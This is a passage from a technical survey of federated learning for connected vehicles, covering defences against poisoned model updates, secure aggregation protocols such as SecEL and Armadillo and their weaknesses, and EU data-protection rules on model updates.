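Sagduyu and colleagues also use game theory to study when attacking and defending are worth the cost. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it, and attacking costs as much as a 50% chance of success is worth. A permanent defence makes attacking unprofitable, so attacks stop. The defender then has no reason to keep running the defence, but once it stops, attacks resume. If the defence costs as much as the defender would lose from a 15% chance of a successful attack, the defender eventually runs it half the time and the attacker attacks a quarter of the time. Halving the cost of the defence would also halve the frequency of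 attacks. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real costs. A carmaker would probably leave the defence on, since one successful attack could cause a crash.

### Clipping, medians and trusted data

An edge server that can read the updates has other defences. It can clip them, as described earlier, to limit their length. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and a median keeps only the middle value. Krum compares whole updates and uses the one closest to the others. FLTrust has the server train on a small, trusted dataset of its own and compare each car's update with the result. The server gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction and none to those that point the opposite way, and it rescales them all to the length of its own update.

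In the earlier example, the honest updates average 0.2 and the attacker sends 10. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Attacker with one identity | Attacker with five identities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.16 | 5.64 |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.23 | 5.81 |
| Median | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| FLTrust, if the server's own update is 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

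Clipping never completely removes an attacker's influence, but it still offers some protection if the attacker gains a majority. FLTrust does not need an honest majority. However, in a model with millions of parameters, an attacker can send an update that mostly agrees with the server's and differs only in the parameters that matter for the attack.

Mia and Amini tested their 14 rules on photographs of traffic lights. They simulated 20 vehicles, five of them hostile, and trained a small image network for 200 rounds under each of seven attacks. Some of the results were:

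| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.74% | 51.30% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.45% | 98.26% |
| Median | 99.17% | 98.00% |
| Krum | 98.38% | 84.31% |
| FLTrust | 98.60% | 98.18% |
| FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and noise | 99.41% | 99.05% |
| FoolsGold | 51.20% | 45.88% |

Plain averaging failed against only one attack, which plants a backdoor and then enlarges the hostile updates. Under the other six, its accuracy was at least 97.97%. Krum did worst against an attack designed to defeat it. FoolsGold failed even without an attack, perhaps because honest cars that photograph similar traffic lights also send similar updates.

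High accuracy does not show that a rule is safe, as the road-condition attack described earlier made clear. Mia and Amini report overall accuracy, which could hide a similar failure on one colour of light, and do not report how often the backdoor's trigger worked. The task may also have been too easy, since the images come from video, where neighbouring frames look much alike.

### How attacks fare under practical conditions

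These studies assume powerful attackers. A quarter of the vehicles were hostile in Mia and Amini's study, 30% in the road-condition study, and up to 70 of the 94 vehicles with data in the study by Demir and colleagues. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such assumptions exaggerate the risk. They tested six backdoor attacks with 1 to 10 hostile participants out of 100. The server picked ten participants at random in each round and used plain averaging. Devices differed in speed, and some updates failed to arrive. The data were images, text and tables, with no driving data.

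Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under idealised conditions, but results varied widely under practical ones. Some attacks still worked well on small photographs, film reviews and news articles. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the EdgeCase attack stayed effective while three others had little success. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, one attack succeeded at a particular share of hostile participants, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share, which an operator would notice. Adding hostile participants did not always make an attack stronger.

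Random selection explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 participants to be 99% certain of getting at least four of the ten places in a round. Random selection adds no overhead, which matters because few operators have anything better. Of the 14 federated learning platforms the paper lists, 11 have no aggregation rule that resists poisoning.

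A carmaker that draws participants from its whole fleet gets the same protection. If 1% of the fleet is hostile and the carmaker picks 20 cars at random for a round, the chance that six or more of them are hostile is about one in 29 million. If 10% of the fleet is hostile, the chance is about one in 89.

A single roadside unit has to work with the cars in range, and attackers can choose to drive into range. An attacker who parks six cars at a quiet junction could control 30% of the participants in every training round. Chen and colleagues' findings therefore apply much better to fleet-wide training than to an edge server that trains a model for its own junction.

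### Honest updates that look like attacks

EdgeCase attacks use inputs that honest participants rarely have, so few honest updates counteract them. Rare road conditions give attackers such inputs and also make honest cars look suspicious. Suppose two of 20 cars have driven through floodwater and raise a parameter by 0.5, while the other 18 leave it at 0. The average is 0.05, so the model learns a little about floods. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end. Krum would almost certainly choose an update from one of the other 18 cars.

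If the two cars were attackers, the server would also see a few updates that agree with each other and differ from the rest, so it cannot use statistics alone to tell attackers from honest cars with unusual data. A stricter filter rejects more attacks, but also more of the unusual data that made it worth training across many cars.

Trusted data help only if they cover the conditions a car encounters. If the server's own images come from dry summer roads, FLTrust may give little weight to an honest update from a snowstorm. An operator could collect trusted images of floods, snow and roadworks, but one that already had good coverage of every rare condition would have less need for the fleet's data. The operator could also request evidence from a car, such as the weather report for its route, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

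In asynchronous training, an honest update can look wrong because it arrives late. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1.2. A car downloads the model when the value is 1.0 and computes an update of +0.2. Before it uploads the update, other cars push the value up to 1.3. Cars that start from this new version compute −0.1, so the late update has the opposite sign. FLTrust would give it no weight. The server could instead compare the late update with a trusted update computed from the same old version, but it would have to store every recent version and train from each.

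A filter has few updates to compare when the buffer is small. If 10% of arriving updates are hostile, attackers hold a majority in about one in 36 buffers of three updates, but in only one in 6,800 buffers of ten. Attackers who park beside the unit can supply a larger share, such as the 22% in an earlier example. At that share, they hold a majority in about one in eight buffers of three and one in 96 buffers of ten. A server that applies each update as it arrives has no group to take a median of, so it can use only clipping, trusted data and comparisons with past updates.

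### Checking an update that the server cannot read

The median, Krum and FLTrust all need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Clipping is also difficult, because a masked number looks equally random whether the original value is 0.2 or 10,000. One hostile car could ruin the sum without the server being able to identify that car.

The server could divide the cars into small groups, obtain the sum of each group's updates and take the median of those sums. With 20 cars in four groups of five, however, each update is hidden among only four others, and two hostile cars in different groups can corrupt half of the sums. Alternatively, several servers could compute the filter jointly on secret shares, so that none of them sees an update. Mia and Amini tried this with FLTrust and found that the model took longer to converge.

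*Armadillo* takes a third approach, in which each car proves that its hidden update is within set limits:

1. The car encrypts its update with a fresh key and splits the key into shares for a committee of other devices.
2. It publishes commitments, which fix the update, the key and the shares without revealing them.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the encryption is correct, that no entry of the update exceeds one limit and that the length of the whole update is within another.
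4. The server checks the proof and drops any car that fails.
5. Each committee member checks its share against the commitment. If they do not match, it sends the server evidence, and the server removes that car for everyone.
6. The members add up their shares for the remaining cars, which lets the server decrypt the sum. Error correction repairs wrong totals from a limited number of lying members.

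The fifth step ensures all members add up shares from the same cars. If one member included a cheating car and another left it out, their totals would be inconsistent and the server could not recover the key.

The proof of size relies on the fact that any whole number from 0 upwards is the sum of four squares. Suppose the limit is 6 and the hidden entry is 5. The car calculates 36 − 25 = 11, which is 9 + 1 + 1 + 0, and proves that 5² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 0² = 36 without revealing any of the numbers except the limit. If the entry were 7, the remainder would be −13, which is not a sum of squares. The arithmetic wraps round at a very large prime, so a cheating car might try to use huge numbers whose squares add up to the equivalent of −13. The car therefore also proves that all the hidden numbers are small.

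An ordinary car sends one message, and only the committee takes part in the later steps. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a complete aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds. ACORN-robust, an earlier protocol with the same guarantee, took at least 203 to 341 seconds because it needs 9 to 13 exchanges with all the clients. Many cars would drive away before those exchanges finished.

The proofs take a lot of computing time and bandwidth for anything but a small model. On one core of a recent laptop chip, a client needed about 1.1 seconds for 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for 16,000, with uploads of 166 and 660 kilobytes. If time and upload size keep growing at the same rate, the routing model would need about 27 seconds and 1.1 megabytes, compared with 3.7 kilobytes for its plain one-bit update. A car could compute the proof between roadside units, but the upload would be almost ten times the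 size of the 32-bit updates that already failed two times in three. At the same rate, ResNet-18 would need about three hours and 374 megabytes. *Armadillo* is designed for small models and treats very large ones as out of scope.

The committee is also large, with 512 members in the tests, so it would have to consist of parked cars or other devices that stay connected. The protocol assumes an honest-but-curious server. A dishonest one could pass on an honest car's encrypted share with a false commitment, and the committee member's complaint would then reveal the share. A quantum computer could also break the encryption of the shares, so someone who recorded the uploads now might read the updates later.

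### What a bounded update can still do

Limiting the size of each update stops a single car from overwhelming the average. *Armadillo* cites an analysis in which a limit that 90% of honest updates meet almost eliminates attacks that work by enlarging the update. The other 10% of honest updates must be scaled down, and these may well include updates from cars that encountered something new.

Cars that train normally on false labels send updates of ordinary size, so their proofs pass. If two of 20 cars are hostile and no update may be longer than 1, they can shift the average by at most 0.1 per round, which could add up to 5 over 50 rounds. Honest cars counteract this shift only if their own data contradict the false labels, and they may have no such data for a rare condition or a secret trigger.

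Privacy noise can give a malicious car more influence, even when each update is bounded. In Salehi and colleagues' one-bit scheme, the server has to scale up each bit to get the right average. With a privacy budget of 1 per parameter, it counts "up" as +0.043 and "down" as −0.043, although honest training can change the parameter by at most 0.02. A malicious car that always sends "up" therefore has about 2.2 times the influence of the most extreme honest car. This rises to 6.7 times with a budget of 0.3. With a budget of 1 for the whole upload, it is about 1,700 times if the cars use independent noise and about 1,980 times if they use the paired version. If the car does this for only a few of the 29,653 parameters, the server would have trouble telling its upload from an honest one.

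Secure aggregation does not hide the finished model, so the server can still test it. Before releasing a new version, the server could run it on a fixed set of labelled road images and reject it if it mistakes water for dry road more often than the previous version did. This test catches the kinds of mistakes that the images were chosen to reveal. It does not show which car caused them, and it will probably miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the images.

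## Can one scheme provide privacy, checking and recovery together?

SecEL, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2020, was an early attempt to give vehicles privacy, checking and recovery together. It hides each car's update, lets the cars check the base station's sum and still produces a result when some cars lose their connection. DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, lists the paper only as a preprint, and no later version or published critique has turned up. The weaknesses described below come from analysing its equations, and nobody appears to have confirmed them in print.

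### How SecEL works

All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, p. A round has five phases:

1. Setup. Each vehicle i picks a random polynomial Vᵢ(x) and sends every other vehicle j the share Vᵢ(j). Any t shares determine the polynomial. Each vehicle also sends a random number to all the others, and these numbers add up to the tag key, s, which every vehicle knows.
2. Masking. The vehicle feeds Vᵢ(0) into a pseudorandom generator to get a mask for each parameter. It feeds Vᵢ(i) into the same generator to get tag pads, which are random numbers that protect the tags. For each parameter, it uploads a masked update and a tag:

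   masked update = update + mask

   tag = (tag pad − masked update) / s

3. Aggregation. The base station adds up the masked updates to get c₁ and the tags to get c₂. It returns both, with a list of the vehicles whose messages did not arrive.
4. Verification. The vehicles choose a leader at random. The leader collects shares from the others and rebuilds the total of the tag pads. The vehicles accept the result if s × c₂ + c₁ equals that total.
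5. Decryption. The vehicles rebuild the total of the masks and subtract it from c₁.

Here is a round with two vehicles, one parameter, p = 97 and s = 5:

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Total modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mask | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Masked update | 23 | 34 | c₁ = 57 |
| Tag pad | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Tag | 81 | 42 | c₂ = 26 |

Vehicle 1's tag is (40 − 23) / 5. Dividing 17 by 5 modulo 97 gives 81, because 5 × 81 = 405, which leaves a remainder of 17. The check gives 5 × 26 + 57 = 187, which leaves 90, so the vehicles accept the result. They then calculate 57 − 50 = 7, the sum of the two updates. (The paper's formula for this last step starts from c₂, apparently a misprint, since 26 − 50 would leave 73.)

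The cars remove the masks and update their own copies of the model, so the base station never sees the unmasked sum and cannot send out a doctored model. The station also has no current model to give to a car that has just driven into range, so that car would have to get one from another car.

### Restoring a lost share

A car with a poor connection may miss some of the shares that others send it during setup. SecEL can restore them with a symmetric bivariate polynomial, a formula in two variables that gives the same value when the variables trade places. Take

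F(x, y) = 20 + 3x + 3y + 2xy

The secret is F(0, 0) = 20, and vehicle j holds the line F(x, j). Vehicle 1 therefore holds 23 + 5x, vehicle 2 holds 26 + 7x and vehicle 3 holds 29 + 9x.

If vehicle 3 loses its line, vehicle 1 puts x = 3 into its own line and sends the result, 38. Vehicle 2 does the same and sends 47. Since F(3, 1) equals F(1, 3), these numbers are also the values of vehicle 3's line at x = 1 and x = 2. The line rises by 9 between them, so it must be 29 + 9x. The symmetry also lets each pair of vehicles calculate a shared encryption key without further messages. For vehicles 1 and 2, the key is F(1, 2) = 33.

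Restoring a car requires t helpers, but t vehicles with shares can already open the sum without that car, so restoration doesn't let a round survive more dropouts at that moment. The restored car can, however, read the result and stand in for a helper that drives away later. Restoration also requires the car to have sent out its own shares during setup, because otherwise nobody could remove its mask.

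SecEL tolerates many missing shares of the masks, but it has no such backup for the tag key. The key is the sum of numbers from all the vehicles, so a vehicle that misses even one of them calculates a different key. Its tag then makes c₂ wrong, and the vehicles reject a correct sum.

### One key for every vehicle

A single vehicle can defeat SecEL's check by revealing the tag key to the base station. In this example, the station could then send c₁ = 67 and c₂ = 24. The check gives 5 × 24 + 67 = 187, which again leaves a remainder of 90, so every vehicle accepts the result and calculates 67 − 50 = 17 instead of 7.

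Separate keys would prevent this. In Bottoni and colleagues' scheme, each participant signs its update with its own secret key and publishes a matching verification key. The server combines the signatures, and participants check the result against the verification keys of everyone on the list. An accomplice can then sign false data only in its own name. The scheme needs a trusted party to create the initial parameters, though that party can go offline afterwards. It relies on the underlying secure aggregation protocol to recover from dropouts.

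### Why the masks are a problem

SecEL's check compares the sum of several generator outputs with one output computed from the sum of the keys. The two match only if the generator is additive, meaning that

output for key A + output for key B = output for key (A + B)

An ordinary pseudorandom generator doesn't have this property. Suppose it turns the keys 8 and 9 into the tag pads 40 and 50. Its output for the sum of the keys, 17, is unrelated to those pads, say 12. The vehicles would compare the sum of the pads, 90, with 12 and reject an honest result.

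A public generator that is exactly additive modulo p fixes the check but makes the masks insecure. Its output for key 2 must be twice its output for key 1, its output for key 3 three times, and so on. Anyone can calculate the output for key 1, so every mask is a known multiple of the car's secret. A base station that knows the update for one parameter can therefore calculate the secret and all the other updates. For example, if the secret is 10 and the multiples for two parameters are 2 and 7, the masks are 20 and 70. A car with the updates 3 and 5 uploads 23 and 75. A base station that knows the first update is 3 subtracts it from 23 and divides the result by 2 to get the secret, then calculates the second update as 75 − 7 × 10 = 5.

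The station may already know the update for one parameter, since parts of a neural network that never respond to a car's images have an update of zero. It could also guess the update, trying at most 65,536 values if updates are 16-bit. A wrong guess makes the other parameters come out as enormous random numbers, so the right guess is easy to recognise.

Vehicles could keep an ordinary generator if they rebuilt each vehicle's keys separately, ran the generator on each key and added the outputs. The paper describes rebuilding keys this way, but doing so lets the leader calculate each vehicle's mask as well as its tag pad. Suppose the masks and tag pads in the example are the keys themselves. Vehicle 1's polynomial is then 20 + 20x, and vehicles 2 and 3 hold the shares 60 and 80. A leader who collects both shares to find the tag pad, V₁(1) = 40, can also calculate the mask, V₁(0) = 20. If the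 leader colludes with the base station, which has the masked update of 23, they can calculate that vehicle 1's update was 3. They can do the same for every other vehicle in the round.

Choosing the leader at random only delays this. If one of 20 cars colludes with the station, it has a 5% chance of leading any given round and a 64% chance of leading at least once in 20 rounds.

Additive generators can be secure if they are only approximately additive. OPA, the one-message scheme described earlier, gets its security from rounding, and adding noise can serve the same purpose.

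Weng and colleagues also describe an alternative that reuses the setup from round to round. It puts the masked values into exponents and explicitly requires an additive generator, so knowing one parameter still helps an attacker. It is also slow, because a car needs up to about 65,536 steps to read a 32-bit sum out of an exponent, even with a table of 65,536 entries. For ResNet-18's 11.7 million parameters, that is up to 770 billion steps.

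### What the tests of SecEL cover

Weng and colleagues simulated SecEL in about 200 lines of Python on a desktop computer with a 2.7 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. Setup took 3.64 seconds for 100 parties and less than 20 seconds for fewer than 400. Decryption was the slowest phase because it involved rebuilding the masks.

They also trained a model on MNIST with up to a third of 100 parties failing to upload in each round. Accuracy fell slightly as more parties failed. The simulation chose the failing parties at random, so it did not test the bias against fast cars. It also did not include moving vehicles, lost radio messages or attacks, so the results provide no evidence about the scheme's weaknesses.

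For each parameter, a car uploads a 130-bit masked value and a 130-bit tag, together about eight times the usual 32 bits. A ResNet-18 update would be 380 MB. The 29,653-parameter routing model used earlier would need 0.96 MB, which just fits into one car's 1.1 MB share of a 6 Mbit/s link. In the radio simulation, though, most uploads of only 0.11 MB failed at the first attempt. Packing several parameters into each 130-bit number would shrink the upload, but the paper's scheme masks each parameter separately.

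Cars also have to stay in contact after the upload. In the earlier example of 20 cars spaced along the covered road, a SecEL round that needs 7 of them to remain would have to finish training and all five phases within about 20 seconds, or it would fail.

*面向高动态车载网的可验证联邦学习方案* ("A verifiable federated learning scheme for highly dynamic vehicular networks"; 李, 李 and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scheme that avoids most of these exchanges by trusting a central authority. Cars encrypt their updates with a faster version of Paillier, a homomorphic encryption method, and sign them under pseudonyms. The roadside unit passes the encrypted updates to the semi-trusted authority, which adds them up and decrypts the sum.

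In tests with 50 to 500 cars joining at once, updating the group's shared key took about a tenth of a second. But the authority holds the decryption key and receives each car's message, so it could read every update. The scheme checks the cars' signatures but gives the cars no proof that their updates were added correctly. As written, the encryption also uses the same two prime numbers that define the scheme's public elliptic curve, so anyone would be able to decrypt the updates, though this may be a notation error.

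### Replacing one server with several

Del Pozzo and colleagues move most of the work from the cars to a group of servers. With four servers, the fewest that can tolerate a dishonest or failed one, a round works like this:

1. A public formula divides all enrolled cars at random into four separate groups. Each server coordinates one group for that round.
2. A car downloads a model with a certificate from the servers, checks the certificate and trains.
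3. The car clips its update, adds a small share of privacy noise and adds a mask.
4. It splits the secret behind the mask into four shares, any three of which restore it. It encrypts one share for each server and sends everything to its coordinator, with a short notice to the other three servers. The car's work for the round is then finished.
5. The coordinator selects a set number of cars from its group and forwards their encrypted shares. Each server adds up its shares and returns the total, which lets the coordinator remove the masks from the sum.
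6. The servers exchange their group sums. Each averages the sums it has received, and at least three servers must check and sign the resulting model before cars will accept it.

The masks are additive, like those SecEL needs, but the secret is a list of 410 to 710 numbers instead of a single number. Each parameter's mask is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights from a public table. If the secret had only two numbers and the weights for a parameter were (2, 7), a car with the secret (3, 5) would get the mask 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, and a car with the secret (4, 1) would get 2 × 4 + 7 × 1 = 15. The two secrets add up to (7, 6), which gives 2 × 7 + 7 × 6 = 56, the sum of the masks. The servers therefore only need to rebuild the total of the secrets to remove all the masks.

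An attacker who knew enough parameters could solve these equations if they were exact. The privacy noise makes them inexact, so solving them becomes the learning-with-errors problem, a lattice problem that researchers believe is infeasible to solve at the sizes used.

The threshold also stops a coordinator from opening two sums that differ by one car. As with OPA's committee, the coordinator can't get enough answers. Opening both sums takes six, and the four servers give only five if one of them is dishonest.

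These protections depend on who runs the servers. Any three of the four could pool their shares and unmask an individual car's update, so a carmaker that ran all four could read every update.

### A gap in the proofs

To let the servers check one another, each car also sends commitments to its noisy, unmasked update. According to the paper's analysis, the total size of these commitments is proportional to the number of parameters. In the tests, each parameter had only 100,003 possible values. If the commitments contain no secret randomness, a server could therefore recover the update by testing guesses, as with VeriFL's original hashes. The recovered update would still contain the car's share of the privacy noise, but that share is too small to protect one car.

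Adding a random number to each commitment would prevent this. The servers would then need the total of those random numbers to check the sums, but the published pseudocode does not include a message that carries it. The omission may be a simplification, but anyone who implements the protocol has to work out how the servers get the total.

The certificates also have a gap, because the servers send out the first model without a certificate. A dishonest coordinator could use the first round to give its cars a doctored model. Cars could avoid this by getting the first model, or its fingerprint, with their software.

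### When a server stops

If SecEL's only base station fails after the cars have uploaded, the cars can safely send exactly the same messages to another station. They must not reuse the masks after retraining, because that would reveal how their updates had changed. Zhou's two-server scheme lets any number of cars drop out, since each car sends its data only once. But each server holds half of what is needed to read the sum, so a round stops if either server fails.

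In the protocol of Del Pozzo and colleagues, if a coordinator fails, its group's masked updates are lost because no other server has a copy. With four servers, the other three groups can still finish, so a round would lose about a quarter of its updates. The next round would assign the affected cars to new groups. A car has a one in four chance of being assigned to the failed server each time, and about a one in 1,000 chance of being assigned to it five times in a row.

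A second failure stops training, because restoring a secret and signing a model both need three servers. Failures may also happen at the same time, because neighbouring roadside units can share a power supply and servers with the same software can share a bug.

Del Pozzo and colleagues tested server failures by training on MNIST with 1,500 simulated clients and no privacy noise, then shutting down one, two or three servers after the tenth round. The shutdowns did not reduce the final accuracy of the remaining servers' models. Surviving three failures requires at least ten servers, which would be a lot of independent operators for one road network.

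### Including the late cars

Each coordinator waits until the servers have confirmed that more than three-quarters of all enrolled cars have finished, then picks the cars it has included least often. If it used the first updates to arrive, it would keep choosing the same well-connected cars. The other servers count its choices and refuse to help if it favours some cars too much.

The researchers tested this rule with 1,500 clients, half of them slow to reply, and one server. CIFAR-5m is a large set of small photographs:

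| What the slow clients held | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the image categories | About 50% accuracy on MNIST and 45% on CIFAR-5m | 98% and about 72% |
| 90% of the data | 158 rounds to reach 95% on MNIST; 73.4% accuracy on CIFAR-5m | 24 rounds; 82.6% |
| 10% of the data | Slightly faster training | Slightly slower training |

The rule matters most when slow clients hold data that nobody else has, as cars on roads with poor coverage might. When slow clients held half of the categories, accuracy on CIFAR-5m still swung by up to 11.7 percentage points during training.

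The rule also reduces the privacy noise, because no car contributes in every round. With 1,500 clients, of which 374 may stop, 128 updates per group and 200 rounds, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 24 contributions per car if there is one server. The noise can then be about a third of what 200 contributions would require. With four servers, the limit rises to about 95, since each server keeps its own count, and the noise is about two-thirds of what 200 contributions would require. Using more servers to tolerate more server failures therefore makes the model less accurate for the same privacy budget.

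Each group sum contains exactly the planned number of updates, so cars that drop out do not leave the sum with too little noise. If too few cars in a group respond, its coordinator skips the round and uses the other groups' sums.

### Accuracy and computing costs

With a privacy budget of 5 for the whole of training, Del Pozzo and colleagues counted the rounds needed to reach 80% accuracy on MNIST:

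| Updates in each group sum | No faulty server tolerated | Two faulty servers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 102 | Nearly 300 |
| 128 | 57 | 66 |

FLDP, an earlier scheme with similar masks, reached 80% only with 128 updates. Small fleets did badly when the system had to tolerate two faulty servers. With 300 clients and 32 updates per group, the model did not reach 80% within 200 rounds.

The clipping limits a car's whole update, so the privacy budget can cover everything the car contributes. A budget of 5 is still a loose limit, because it allows an attacker's confidence to rise from 50% to 99.3%, ignoring delta.

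The researchers report that the cryptography took about a tenth as long as training for a client with plenty of data. Training on 2,000 images took 1.69 seconds, but that was for a model with 550,000 parameters, while the cryptographic tests used 25,000 except when varying the model's size. A client's cryptographic work grows with the model, so the ratio may not hold for larger models. Adding clients did not increase the work for each client, but it slowed FLDP considerably.

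### How it would fit on a road

A car sends its data once and can then drive away, which suits a short contact window. The rest of the protocol suits a large fleet better than the cars at a single roadside unit. Twenty cars are too few, because the researchers found that cars were included evenly only when group sizes met certain conditions. With four servers, the smallest groups that meet these conditions have 11 cars, 5 of which contribute, so the protocol needs at least 44 cars and hides each update among only four others. Groups that contribute 16 updates, the fewest in the accuracy tests, would need at least 132 cars in total.

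Waiting for enough cars to take part is a bigger obstacle. With 1,000 enrolled cars, of which 249 may stop, a round can't finish until 751 have taken part. If cars could upload only while passing a particular roadside unit, a round might take days. The protocol also assumes that the network eventually delivers every message, so a car that drives out of range halfway through an upload must be able to continue it elsewhere.

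With the numbers used in the tests, the masked update needs 17 bits per parameter, or 25 MB for ResNet-18, compared with 47 MB for an ordinary update. The shares for four servers add only about 7 KB. But if each parameter has its own 33-byte commitment, the whole upload grows to about 411 MB. Computing the commitments could also be slow, since zkFL's elliptic-curve commitments for the same model took 10 to 20 minutes.

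Overnight training over home Wi-Fi would remove most of these problems. The four servers could then be in data centres run by, for example, a carmaker, a road authority, a mobile operator and a university. Roadside units would only relay messages they cannot read, and the round would no longer lose a server if one unit failed.

### Both schemes against the eight requirements

The table applies the eight requirements set out earlier to both schemes. The column for Del Pozzo and colleagues assumes four servers.

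| Requirement | SecEL | Del Pozzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Update privacy | No, if the leader colludes with the base station | Yes, if commitments are randomised and no three servers collude |
| Correct sum | Only if no vehicle reveals the tag key | Yes, with at most one dishonest server |
| Correct list of contributors | Partly: the sum matches the list, but the station can leave cars out | Partly: coordinators leave cars out by design, under rules that limit favouritism |
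| One model for all | Partly: cars compute the model themselves, but different lists could lead to different models | No, but each model after the first has a certificate |
| Recovery from dropouts | Yes for cars, if t remain and all receive the tag key; no for the station | Yes, for fewer than a quarter of cars and one server |
| Admission of real vehicles | Needs a separate system | Cars sign their messages, but registering them needs a separate system |
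| Bounded influence | No | No |
| Completion within the contact window | Unlikely, since cars must stay after the upload | One upload per car, but too large for big models |

The servers in the newer protocol hold slightly different models because each averages whichever group sums reach it in time. This fails the requirement as written, although the certificate largely achieves the requirement's purpose. A dishonest server cannot send one car the correct model and everyone else a doctored one, because it cannot get the doctored model signed. Shuffling the groups each round also keeps the models from drifting far apart.

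Neither scheme limits the harm a car can do by submitting a false update. In the protocol of Del Pozzo and colleagues, the servers would sign a model ruined by one car's oversized update because they had added up the updates correctly. They could require each car to prove that its update is within a size limit, as in *Armadillo*, but for ResNet-18 each car would need about three hours to compute the proof.

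## What do data-protection and vehicle-security rules require?

In the European Union, a carmaker that trains a model across its customers' cars must follow data-protection rules, which limit what it may do with information about people. Its cars must also gain type approval before they go on sale, and the type-approval rules impose duties on cybersecurity and software updates. The United States and China restrict which companies may handle vehicle data or supply vehicle software, which can affect who may run an edge server.

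### Is a model update personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A list of parameter changes can therefore be personal data even if a human reader cannot interpret it.

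Whether a model update is personal data can depend on who holds it. In a 2023 case involving the truck maker Scania, the EU's Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number (VIN) is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. In 2025 it held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. A carmaker that can match a pseudonym to a customer almost certainly holds personal data when it receives that car's update. A road authority without the customer records has a stronger argument that the update is not personal data in its hands, but that argument weakens if the update reveals the car's identity or starting road, as in some of the attacks described earlier.

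*Federated Learning* (2025), by the Spanish data-protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that model updates are anonymous. Before the system starts, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) should assess whether anyone could extract information about a person from what the devices exchange. The paper rates this risk as lower than that of sharing the raw data and expects that only a fraction of the training data could be reconstructed. In the United Kingdom, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) recommends that operators check whether an attacker could observe a single participant's update and, if so, add other privacy techniques.

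Secure aggregation strengthens the case that the edge server holds no personal data, but that legal conclusion depends on the same assumptions about collusion as the cryptography does.

A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, applies whether or not the update is personal data. It requires consent for storing information on a user's device or reading information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested or for transmitting a message. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, confirmed in its 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles that a car can count as such a device. Sending the car a model to train and collecting its update would therefore normally need consent, since drivers don't need to train the carmaker's model to use their cars. The same guidelines recommend processing data inside the vehicle wherever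 possible, which favours federated learning over uploading recordings.

Drivers cannot consent on behalf of the pedestrians their cars film. To process this footage, a carmaker would probably rely on its legitimate interests, which requires meeting three conditions. The interest must be lawful and real, there must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. Federated learning helps with the second condition, but the third is harder to meet because pedestrians have no relationship with the carmaker and may not expect to help train its model.

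### Is the trained model personal data?

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set is insignificant, both from the model's parameters and from its answers to queries. Regulators decide case by case, and the carmaker has to supply the evidence.

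That evidence can include the threat model, the ratio of training data to parameters, and tests of membership inference and reconstruction. The EDPB cautions that passing such tests shows resistance only to the attacks tested. It also says a public model needs to withstand more kinds of attackers than an internal one. A model installed in every customer's car is closer to a public model, because any owner can try to extract its parameters.

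In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook*. Negotiations on the final text could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On 17 November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site Netzpolitik still described the GDPR changes as planned. The existing definition therefore appears to remain in force in December 2026.

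The Council also wants to drop the consent requirement when access to a device is necessary to provide a service, measure an audience or keep the device secure. Training a general driving model does not clearly fit any of these purposes.

### What cars already send

Whether an update identifies someone also depends on what other information is available. Researchers at Northeastern University and Consumer Reports examined this in *Automatic Transmission: An Empirical Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Vehicle Ecosystem*, published in September 2026. According to Walford's *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (2026), they tested 21 vehicles from model years 2022 to 2025, using a tent that blocks radio signals and a Wi-Fi access point that logged outgoing traffic. They collected data from parked cars, normal driving and deliberately reckless driving, and accepted all terms and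 conditions.

Nearly every carmaker in the test sent driver-related data to outside companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers also tested 30 companion phone apps:

- 28 sent data to at least one outside advertising or analytics company.
- Seven sent at least one identifying detail, such as the owner's name, the VIN or a precise location.
- Those seven were four General Motors apps, HondaLink, MyNissan and the Lincoln app, which shared the VIN along with an email address or location.

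Because much of the traffic was encrypted, the study is better evidence of where data went than of what each message contained. It did not test federated learning, but it shows that a company could hold a VIN, an email address and a location for the same car, and could use them to link an update that reveals the car's route to a named person. Keeping camera footage in the car does not prevent these other transmissions.

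In the tests, the Mercedes-Benz EQS, Range Rover and Buick Envista contacted outside domains but sent no advertising or tracking traffic, so connecting a car to the internet does not inevitably produce such traffic.

### Who is responsible?

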